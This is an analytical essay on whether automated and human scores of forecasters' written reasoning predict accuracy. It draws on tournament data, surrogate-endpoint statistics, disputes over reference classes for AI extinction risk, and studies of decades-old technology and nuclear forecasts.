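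Screening is also less useful to someone who plans to combine the forecasts. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and combined only the ten or twenty with the best EQM scores. This improved the combined forecast little, especially when they used the median, which already limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts. So an office that has forty memos and only wants a number can take the median of all forty. Screening makes more sense if an official will read five of the memos and act on them.

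The results are more encouraging for ranking people. Forecaster-level accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations within the bottom third of EQM scores, 0.12 within the middle third and 0.08 within the top third. The score is still most useful at the bottom, but it has some value among good forecasters. If an organiser turned away the lowest-scoring third of applicants, a correlation of 0.51 implies that about 27% of those rejected would have been better than the median forecaster.

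Selecting forecasters also improved the combined forecasts more than selecting individual rationales did. The clearest gains came from selecting forecasters by past accuracy or by their average EQM score for the season. But that average included rationales written later in the season, which an organiser would not have when making the selection.

A long track record is a better guide, but it takes time to build. According to the blog post *the forecasting proficiency test*, reliably telling forecasters apart takes on the order of 100 questions. A set of ten or more rationales could be ready much sooner. For newcomers, the same post describes an alternative to the EQMs, a short test of cognitive tasks involved in forecasting, which may also give a decent early indication of skill.

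The EQMs are least suited to deciding between the AI experts and the superforecasters, because most rationales from both groups would presumably score above the bottom third.

### What human readers reward

Most people who receive a forecast with a written explanation judge it by reading the explanation. Karvetski and colleagues could test how well this works because, in the last season of ACE, the organisers asked forecasters on a parallel platform to rate some rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The raters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, and they had a checklist from the tournament's training course that covered steps such as finding comparable past cases and considering unlikely events.

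The sample included 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated at 0.07 with forecast-level accuracy, so someone choosing between two forecasts by their rationales' ratings would pick the more accurate one about 52% of the time. The EQM score correlated at 0.23 on the same rationales, which raises that figure to about 57%. Averaging over each person's rationales raised the correlation to 0.40 for human ratings and 0.50 for the EQMs. That comparison covers only 141 forecasters, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

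The raters often disagreed with one another. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24. Kappa measures agreement and equals 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It would be natural to blame the weak result for single forecasts on this disagreement, but the numbers don't support that. The average rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging cancels much of the noise. Two raters' marks had an average correlation of 0.33, so the expected correlation between the average of 11 raters and the average of another 11 is

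11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) = 0.84

Ratings with no noise would then have had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.08 (0.07 / √0.84), so hiring more raters of the same kind would barely raise the correlation.

The problem was mostly what the raters valued. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's length, but length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in this sample (−0.03). They also gave too much weight to facts, although rationales full of facts do tend to accompany more accurate forecasts. The raters could generally tell good signs from bad ones, but they misjudged how much each mattered. For example, they hardly penalised extreme confidence, even though it was one of the best signs of an inaccurate forecast.

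The comparison was not quite fair to the humans, who saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. Without the probability, a reader can't notice when someone calls an event very unlikely and then gives it a 60% chance. This matters because the match between forecast and rationale has the largest positive weight in the EQM score. A fairer test would show the probability to both or to neither. Hiding it from GPT-4o would also reveal how much of the score's success comes from the reasoning and how much from the probability itself.

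### The test on a second dataset

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, about eight years after ACE finished, so the model could have learned the outcomes of some of the questions in training. If so, outcome bias might have affected its marks.

A second dataset avoids this problem because its questions resolved in the summer of 2025. It comes from Team Dynamics, an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute on how team discussion affects accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues used the forecasts that people made alone, before joining a team. After filtering, they had 42,809 rationales on 24 questions. The forecasters were different people from those in ACE, and they estimated quantities instead of the probabilities of events. For each quantity, they gave three values that they thought it had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

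The researchers adjusted the wording of five patterns to fit this format but kept the ACE weights. The EQM score correlated at 0.16 with forecast-level accuracy and 0.46 with forecaster-level accuracy, only a little lower than in ACE. This result, the strongest evidence in the study, suggests that the original results did not depend much on the model's knowledge of outcomes and that the weights were not tailored to the quirks of one tournament.

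Participants rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecasts. For single forecasts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the EQMs. For forecasters, the correlation was 0.33, against 0.46 for the EQMs. If used to pick the more accurate of two forecasts, the human ratings would be right 56% of the time and the EQMs 55%. For picking the more accurate of two forecasters, the figures would be 61% and 65%.

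The one-point lead for single forecasts is statistically clear (p < 0.001), but all 42,809 rationales concern the same 24 questions, and a different set might reverse it. The difference between the two groups of human raters is larger. Their ratings had a correlation with accuracy of 0.07 in ACE and 0.19 here. The raters, questions and instructions all differed, so the cause of the increase is unknown. Having a practical reason to look for information that would improve their forecasts may have helped the second group. They still tended to rate longer rationales higher. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.53 with their ratings, more than any of the sixty patterns had.

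Someone who can get both kinds of score should probably use both for single forecasts. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.26, so each contains some information that the other lacks. By the standard formula for two predictors, the best weighted combination would have had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.22 in this dataset, which corresponds to 57% of pairs. For forecasters, adding the human ratings would have raised the correlation only from 0.46 to about 0.48.

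### Whether better reasoning causes better forecasts

All these results are correlations. EQM scores may correlate with accuracy because the reasoning in the rationale produces better forecasts, or because careful people both forecast well and write careful explanations. A rationale might also be a justification the forecaster made up after settling on a number. Forecasters also leave out hunches they can't put into words and reasons they have no time to type.

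For screening on familiar kinds of question, the cause of the correlation hardly matters as long as the correlation holds. It matters a lot if someone trains forecasters to reason in ways that score well, or tells them how the scoring works. In both of the study's datasets, people wrote without knowing that anyone would score their writing with the EQMs. If funders began to reward high scores, applicants could learn to mention base rates and deadlines without thinking any harder about them.

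An experiment within ACE gives some reason for concern that training can change forecasters' rationales without making their forecasts much more accurate. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a probability course that taught them to find comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who had no training. The trained group wrote longer rationales, which contained more statistical reasoning and more facts even after adjusting for length. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate, with averages of −0.12 and −0.13 standard deviations. Training did seem to improve accuracy in the first of the three seasons studied, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

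The course changed how people wrote without reliably changing how well they forecast. This shows that a pattern researchers expect to go with accuracy can become more common while accuracy stays the same. It doesn't show that people could raise their whole EQM score in the same way, because the patterns that improved most have little or no weight in it. A better experiment would train people in the patterns that carry the most weight and then measure both their scores and their accuracy.

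The Team Dynamics questions, like the ACE questions, resolved fairly quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute registered its plan for the experiment in March 2025, only months before the outcomes were known. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated reasoning scores with accuracy on questions that resolve more than two years after the forecast.

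## Why a score that works over months may fail over decades

When an outcome takes years to observe, medical researchers often measure a surrogate, which is something they can observe sooner. A trial may take a decade to show whether a heart drug helps patients live longer, so researchers measure blood pressure or heart rhythm instead. A reasoning score is a surrogate for accuracy, and it can fail for much the same reasons.

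### What a surrogate has to do

A surrogate that merely correlates with the outcome can mislead. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, explains, the surrogate must predict the outcome and must also capture all of the treatment's influence on it. Leaving aside the timing of events, the second requirement is

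P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the prognosis. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which considers whether changes in the eye can stand in for changes in the brain, calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic.

Heart medicine has a well-known example of an indicator that failed. Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did this, but follow-up showed that they also raised mortality. Irregular beats were a sign of danger, but they did not capture the drugs' other effects on the heart.

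Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this kind of result the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They show that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several formal criteria that statisticians had proposed. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, trace the paradox to unobserved confounders, unmeasured factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

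Forecasters could produce the same paradox. Suppose that 40 out of 100 forecasters choose reference classes well and become five points more accurate when they use a base rate, while the other 60 choose badly and become one point less accurate. If everyone used base rates, average accuracy would be (40 × 5 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 1.4 points higher than if nobody did. But if the 40 skilled forecasters already use them, a funder who starts rewarding base rates changes only what the other 60 do. Scores then rise while average accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

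Even if nobody responds to the score, it may not carry over to a longer horizon. Prentice's condition can be applied here with horizon in place of the treatment. Once a reader knows a forecast's score, they should learn nothing more about its accuracy relative to other forecasts from knowing whether the question runs for three months or 75 years. Most users don't need a condition this strict. Someone who only wants to rank forecasts can still use the score if higher scores go with greater accuracy at both horizons, even if the relationship is weaker at one of them.

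Even this weaker condition could fail if something else causes both good rationales and good forecasts. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out such common causes. In forecasting, diligence could be one. People who follow the news closely probably write better-informed rationales, and they also revise their forecasts as a deadline approaches. The forecaster-level measure that Karvetski and colleagues used rewards those revisions. Some of the 0.51 correlation between EQM scores and forecaster-level accuracy may therefore come from later revisions, which are useless to a government that must act today on a forecast for 2100.

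### How fixed weights can fail

Suppose a reasoning score is the weighted sum of two ingredients, base-rate use (weight 0.8) and causal modelling (weight 0.6). All the numbers in this example are invented. The ingredients are standardised and uncorrelated, and the squares of their weights add up to 1, so the score's correlation with accuracy is the weighted sum of the ingredients' correlations with accuracy.

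On short questions, base-rate use has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and causal modelling has a correlation of 0.1. On long questions, the correlations are −0.1 and 0.2. The score's correlation with accuracy is then

short questions: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

long questions: 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04

Under the normal approximation, someone using the score to choose between two forecasts would pick the more accurate one about 60% of the time on short-term questions and 51% on long-term ones. The judges would have no warning of this drop, because they would mark the same features just as consistently and their scores would look just as sensible.

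Fitting the weights more carefully to the short questions would not help on the long ones. The best weights for the short questions are about 0.95 and 0.32, which raise the correlation on those questions to 0.32. On the long questions, the same weights give a slightly negative correlation of −0.03. The rationales still contain useful information about the long questions, since weights of about −0.45 and 0.89 would give a correlation of 0.22. But a designer could find those weights only from long questions that had resolved.

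### What the EQM weights reward

The real weights suggest which parts of a score might change value. Karvetski and colleagues fitted one set for single forecasts and another for forecasters. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern rises by one standard deviation and the other patterns stay the same. A weight of zero means the regression dropped the pattern.

| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
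|---|---|---|
| Forecast matches rationale | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Attention to timing | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Agreement with a teammate | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| "Inevitable or Impossible" | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Statistical reasoning | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Inside view | 0 | −0.027 |
| Forecast conflicts with rationale | −0.005 | −0.031 |
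| Simplification | −0.005 | −0.036 |

The weights can be misleading because the patterns overlap. For example, extreme confidence gets no weight in the forecaster model, but on its own it is still associated with lower accuracy there. The explanations below are conjectures based on the definitions and the kind of question in the tournament, and no experiment has tested them.

Attention to timing means accounting for how long a question has left to run. This is valuable when the status quo usually lasts until the deadline. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in any month, its probability is 2% with one month left and about 6% with three, so a forecaster who ignores the deadline can easily be wrong by a factor of three. The same arithmetic applies to questions that run to 2100, but attention to timing does much less there to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. An annual risk of 0.01%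 adds up to 0.7% over 75 years, and an annual risk of 0.1% adds up to 7%. Two forecasters could handle timing perfectly and still differ tenfold because they disagree about the annual risk.

Agreeing with a teammate probably helped because the teammate may have seen a news report that the forecaster missed, and because a point that persuades two people who looked separately is more likely to be sound. Agreement may also just have been a sign that the forecaster had been placed on a good team. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have less fresh news to share, and teammates may all have read the same few arguments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns that groupthink becomes more likely as evidence gets scarcer, and that forecasters may treat the published medians from the XPT as a starting point. The EQM score cannot offset this by rewarding dissent, because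 disagreement with teammates was one of the ten patterns the researchers dropped as too rare.

The weight on "Inevitable or Impossible" would be the most dangerous to carry over to forecasts about decades. This pattern appears when a forecaster describes an outcome as bound to happen or unable to happen. The researchers had not predicted whether it would be associated with higher or lower accuracy, since such language can reflect either justified confidence or overstatement. In the tournament it was associated with higher accuracy, presumably because many things really are almost impossible within six weeks.

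The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for treating a small risk as zero. If the risk is 1%, a forecast of zero worsens the score by only 0.0001 on average. But for extinction by 2100, the difference between 1% and zero could decide whether a government does anything at all. A forecaster who calls extinction by then impossible is also claiming knowledge that nobody has.

The penalty for extreme confidence looks safer, though it could still be unfair. It applies when a forecaster writes that something "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain, and there are fewer grounds for writing that about an event 75 years away. But someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 0.01% has to write that extinction almost certainly will not happen, while someone who thinks the risk is 10% does not. If the true risk is tiny, the penalty falls on the person who is right. In the tournament, a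 judge could often use the facts of the case to tell justified certainty from overconfidence, but for extinction the judge would need to know roughly how large the risk is.

Penalising simplification is only partly justified for forecasts over decades. More things can interfere with a prediction over decades than over months, so an argument that rests on a single factor is more likely to miss something important. But the penalty is for *over*-simplifying, and a judge can't identify that without a view of how complicated the subject is. Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe find "More intelligent beings dominate less intelligent ones" too simple, while many who fear one think the same of "People have always adapted to new technology".

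Taking the inside view means analysing only the particulars of a case and ignoring precedents. This is plainly a mistake for questions about elections or peace talks, which have hundreds of precedents. Whether it is a mistake for questions about AI catastrophe depends on whether any precedent is close enough to be useful, and people disagree sharply about that.

### The dispute over reference classes

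Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree. Past cases help predict the next one to the extent that the processes that produce them are similar. The similarity is nearly perfect for coin tosses and close for car accidents, where they suggest that using different datasets might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. It is looser for geopolitical events.

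Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on how forecasters can handle events that look unique. In 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Tetlock applies the same reasoning to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from precedent than any of these. They reject three reference classes that others have tried: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. In their view, none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

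Supporters of base rates can reply that an imperfect starting point is better than intuition. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 / 3,002, or about 0.03%, that they will go extinct in the next century. People have also predicted the end of the world many times, often with arguments that their contemporaries found convincing, and have always been wrong. This record is a good reason to distrust even persuasive new predictions of doom.

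Humanity's record of survival and the record of failed extinction predictions are both weaker evidence than they look. Only a species that has survived can examine its own history, so the clean survival record is partly guaranteed. Every past prediction of human extinction must also have failed, or nobody would be here to count the failures. Most importantly, the choice of reference class can determine the estimate. If the relevant class is centuries in which AI systems were more capable than people at everything, there are no past cases. Laplace's rule gives 1/2, or 50%, whenever there are no data, so that number contains no information about AI.

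Supporters of causal models object that a forecaster who uses a base rate assumes the future will work like the past, while people who fear AI catastrophe believe something new will change how the world works. A forecaster can instead ask whether anyone will build AI systems more capable than people, whether people will be able to control them, and whether a loss of control would be fatal. Each question has its own evidence. Before July 1945 there was no record of nuclear explosions, but physicists had good reasons to think one was possible.

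Narayanan and Kapoor do not think causal models can give reliable probabilities for AI either. They contrast AI with asteroid impacts, for which such models work well. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. AI has no comparable physical system to extrapolate from. Some forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

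Errors also multiply along a chain of steps. If each of four probabilities is too high by a factor of two, the final answer is too high by a factor of 16. A causal model at least shows where forecasters disagree, unlike a single base rate for the whole event. But neither approach has a record of success on events like this one, so nobody can yet justify scoring one higher than the other.

A rubric with the item "uses a base rate" favours the forecasts that base rates produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has five items worth two marks each. Fifty forecasters use the history of human survival as a base rate and give human extinction an average probability of 0.3%. Another fifty explain why they think no precedent applies, build causal models and give an average of 5%. Everyone earns full marks on the other four items, so the first fifty score 10 out of 10 and the others score 8.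 If an office keeps only forecasts that score at least 9, the average falls from 2.65% to 0.3%, although nobody has found a mistake in any of the causal models. An item that rewarded explaining the mechanism would push the average towards 5% in the same way.

The EQMs disadvantage causal modellers mainly through penalties, since they give almost no credit for base rates (statistical reasoning has a weight of only 0.001). A forecaster who argues from a causal model about 2100 would probably show more of the inside view (−0.027), more causal reasoning (−0.010), more abstract reasoning about why things happen (−0.010) and more words such as "could" and "might" (−0.008). Being one standard deviation above average on all four would lower the forecaster's score by 0.055, about two-thirds of the rise in average accuracy that Karvetski and colleagues found across the top third of forecasters' scores.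 The penalties could therefore easily change which of two competent forecasters ranks higher.

A designer could reword the item as "considers past cases and explains how far they apply". Both groups could then earn full marks, which is fairer, but the item would no longer help anyone choose between them. The reworded item would also be new, with no evidence yet that it correlates with accuracy at any horizon.

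### Faults that should matter at any horizon

Some faults do not depend on how the world changes. It is a mistake to assign probabilities that add up to 110% to an event and its opposite, whether the question resolves next month or in 2100. A forecaster who leaves out a well-known finding that counts against the conclusion has based the probability on only part of the evidence. If the forecaster's words conflict with the number, one of them does not reflect what the forecaster believes.

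This is a serious argument for keeping part of the score, because the EQMs already give these faults substantial weight. The match between forecast and rationale has the largest weight in both models. That item, its opposite, and confirmation bias (presenting only the evidence for a favoured outcome) together account for about a third of the total weight in each model, ignoring plus and minus signs. This measure is rough because the patterns overlap, but it suggests that the score would keep some of its value over a longer horizon.

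These items might still do little to settle the extinction question. "Very unlikely" fits 3%, 0.38% and 0.01% equally well, so a judge who checks the words against the number would pass all three. Nearly all the ACE rationales showed at least some match between words and number, and careful forecasters would presumably differ even less on this check. Judges would also find it harder to identify ignored evidence when people disagree about what counts as evidence.

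To test whether these faults matter at any horizon, researchers would have to score each item separately on old forecasts with known outcomes. If the argument is right, contradictions and mismatches should correlate with inaccuracy about as strongly in ten-year forecasts as in three-month ones, while attention to timing should matter less in the longer forecasts. If an item's correlation with accuracy is 0.10, researchers would need about 400 independent questions to put it two standard errors from zero. ACE closed about that many questions in four seasons, and all the questions in this test would have to be long-range.

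Researchers could start with an easier test on the ACE data by comparing rationales written months before a deadline with those written in the last two weeks. If the weight on timing changed a lot even over that range while the weight on mismatches stayed the same, the argument would gain some support, though nine months is much shorter than 75 years.

An experiment could test whether faults in reasoning make forecasts less accurate or are just more common among poor forecasters. Researchers would find forecasters whose numbers conflict with their explanations, point out the conflict to a randomly chosen half, and let everyone revise. If those forecasters became more accurate than the rest, that would be a good reason to correct such faults in long-range forecasts too.

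## Testing reasoning scores on old forecasts that have since resolved

Some forecasts from decades ago have now resolved, and a few of the forecasters wrote down their reasons. Researchers could score those reasons and check whether forecasts with higher-scoring reasons were more accurate. This test, called a backtest, is the most direct way to find out whether a reasoning score still predicts accuracy when forecasts take decades to resolve. The main studies of old forecasts measure accuracy but don't score the reasoning.

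### The ideal backtest

An ideal backtest would have five steps:

1. Collect forecasts from 20 to 50 years ago that came with written reasons. Take all of them from a complete source, such as the archive of a planning agency, and not from books about famous predictions.
2. Write resolution criteria for each forecast before looking up what happened. "Reliable weather forecasts", for example, would need a minimum accuracy and a date.
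3. Give the reasons to raters who do not know the outcomes, and have them score the reasoning.
4. Compare each forecast's accuracy with a simple baseline, such as the continuation of an existing trend, so that people who made easy forecasts don't appear skilled.
5. Calculate the correlation between the scores and accuracy, allowing for forecasts that share an author, a topic or a period.

Most old forecasts are poorly suited to testing reasoning scores. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasts rarely include probabilities, and that those expressing any confidence usually do so with words such as "possibly" or "likely". Its review recounts how, in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. The landing failed.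 A researcher who read "fair chance" as 60% would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.36, but the 25% he meant would score 0.06.

For forecasts like this, researchers may do better to record only whether the predicted event happened. But they would lose all information about confidence, which is a large part of what the EQMs measure.

### How many forecasts a backtest needs

Suppose the true correlation between reasoning scores and accuracy is r, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard approximation, the number of independent forecasts they need is

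n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to r when r is small. In the ACE tournament, the EQMs had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, which would take about 215 forecasts to detect. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.07, which would take about 1,600. If the EQMs' correlation fell by half over longer horizons, the number would rise from 215 to about 870.

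These numbers assume that the forecasts are independent, but old forecasts often come in batches. A book with 100 forecasts has one style of argument and one view of the world, and a single surprise, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, can spoil many of its forecasts at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasts from the same book have a correlation of 0.5 in their reasoning scores and 0.1 in their accuracy. The book is then worth only

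100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 17

independent forecasts. Researchers would need about 13 such books, with 1,300 forecasts between them, to match 215 independent ones.

A backtest that compared people would be much smaller. At the forecaster level, the EQMs had correlations with accuracy of 0.51 and 0.46 in the two datasets, and detecting correlations of that size takes only 28 to 35 people. Each person would have to give reasons for many forecasts, and if everyone answered the same questions, the result could depend on a few events.

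### What studies of technology forecasts measured

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge the list. The panel decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. Forecasts about computers and communication did much better than the rest, with about 80% correct.

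*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each of the 100 forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

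Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list. This could mean that they expected that share to come true, or only that they thought each had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book has a separate list of "less likely" innovations, to which it gives chances of up to about 83%. The main list should therefore be more likely than that. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on every item, their average Brier score would have been

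0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

Answering 50% every time would have earned a better score, 0.25, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to say whether they knew more or less than their contemporaries.

The panel's ratings cannot be used as reasoning scores. The book lists all 100 forecasts in five pages, which leaves little room for reasons. The scale also mixes what happened with how sensible the forecast seems. Someone who knows that human hibernation never arrived will more readily ask what Kahn and Wiener were thinking than a reader in 1967 would have.

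*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) came closer to studying reasoning. They tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including the method behind it, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when.

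Readers can see a forecast's method before the outcome, so this is a crude version of the test that a reasoning score needs. But we can learn little from it about the quality of reasoning, because a careful trend extrapolation and a careless one both count as quantitative. People also tend to extrapolate trends in subjects with good data, which may be easier to forecast by any method. The result for experts has a similar problem, since anyone can get a high success rate by predicting only things that are almost certain to happen. Open Philanthropy did not find the study's comparison with random forecasts convincing.

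Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up from the same research group, limited to forecasts of ten years or more, with a target of at least 400 forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some strange results. A 1975 report correctly described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the stations already had them in 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Another report predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true share was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast as wrong because the share had passed 55% in 1985.

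Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up but suggests that other researchers could judge the same forecasts again. The study comes with spreadsheets of the sources, the forecasts and the evidence about outcomes, so it may be the best starting point for a backtest. The source documents are not ideal, because Open Philanthropy looked for ones with substantial analysis, several lines of argument and thoughtful caveats. That makes sense for measuring the accuracy of serious forecasts, but it leaves out most of the bad reasoning. The EQMs are most useful for spotting bad forecasts, so a sample of serious reports would probably make them look weaker than they are.

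The review names a few other evaluations of old forecasts, including a 2018 study by Kott and Perconti, and finds many of the same weaknesses in them.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

A backtest can succeed only if some long-range forecasts are better than others for reasons besides luck. The best evidence comes from questions that Tetlock put to forecasters in 1988 and 1997. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

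Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives a forecaster a reasonable chance of being right over 25 years. They left out countries where the answer was obvious, such as Iceland.

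India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases. The table gives average Brier scores for specialists in each subject, for everyone else, and for two simple rules. One rule gives every case the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other gives every case a probability of zero.

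| Subject | Horizon | Specialists | Others | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

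Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Of the specialists' forecasts above 50%, 23% were false alarms, compared with 45% for the others.

Specialists had no advantage on borders at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. A reasoning score might also work better on some subjects than others, so a successful backtest on weapons programmes would not show that the score works for political upheavals.

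The study has several weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons. The questions were fairly easy, and the period was calm. Still, specialists' forecasts over 25 years beat a rule that used the true frequency, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all long-range political forecasting is guesswork.

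The researchers checked how people added up risk over time, but did not score their rationales. If a country has a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over 10 years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years. Participants' longer forecasts differed from this rule by an average of 8 percentage points. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the horizon grew. Specialists in nuclear weapons came closest to the rule.

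Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that logical forecasters are also more accurate, but the evidence is weak. Specialists also knew more about weapons programmes, which alone could explain their accuracy. In a regression across both subjects, specialists were not significantly closer to the rule than other people (p = 0.31).

If all 34 people who took part in 1997 had written rationales, they would almost have been enough for a backtest at the forecaster level. A similar study today could collect rationales with little extra effort, but its 25-year forecasts would not resolve until the 2050s.

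### How a backtest could mislead

The most serious threat to this test is that raters know what happened. Tetlock and colleagues quote a rationale from 1997 that they call prescient. Its writer worried about South Asia and North Korea, where "international sanctions are no match for nationalist passions", and said that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. All of this proved right. A reader who knows that will find the rationale impressive, but one who doesn't might notice that it gives no evidence for the estimate of 5 to 10 years.

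Even mild outcome bias could ruin a backtest. Suppose that a reasoning score has no relationship with accuracy, and that half of the forecasts came true. Raters who know the outcomes give the correct forecasts slightly higher marks, by an average of d standard deviations. This alone produces a correlation of

r = d / √(d² + 4)

If d is 0.4, r is 0.196, so a bias of less than half a standard deviation would produce a correlation as large as the EQMs' in ACE, even if the score were worthless.

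Old forecasts that people still read are also a biased sample. Open Philanthropy notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list embarrassing failures. In a hypothetical set of 100 well-argued forecasts and 100 poorly argued ones, half of each group comes true. Later writers remember 30 of the well-argued forecasts that came true, as examples of foresight, and ten that failed. They also remember 30 of the poorly argued forecasts that failed, as examples of folly, and ten that came true. Among the forecasts they remember, 75% of the well-argued ones and 25% of the poorly argued ones came true, even though the rate was 50% for both groups in the full set.

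Vague forecasts can also distort the results. One of the best-rated forecasts in *The Year 2000* was "multiple applications for lasers", which almost any history of technology would have satisfied. The panel agreed least about forecasts with ambiguous wording, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit. Lenient judges will mark many such forecasts as correct. If cautious writers tend to qualify their arguments and also word their forecasts loosely, careful reasoning will appear to go with accuracy because the forecasts are vague. Strict criteria help, and a researcher could also drop any forecast whose outcome two people disagree about.

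Even with good criteria, some forecasters can score better than others on questions about catastrophes only because no catastrophe happened. In 1997 the participants in Tetlock's study also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists in nuclear weapons put it at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

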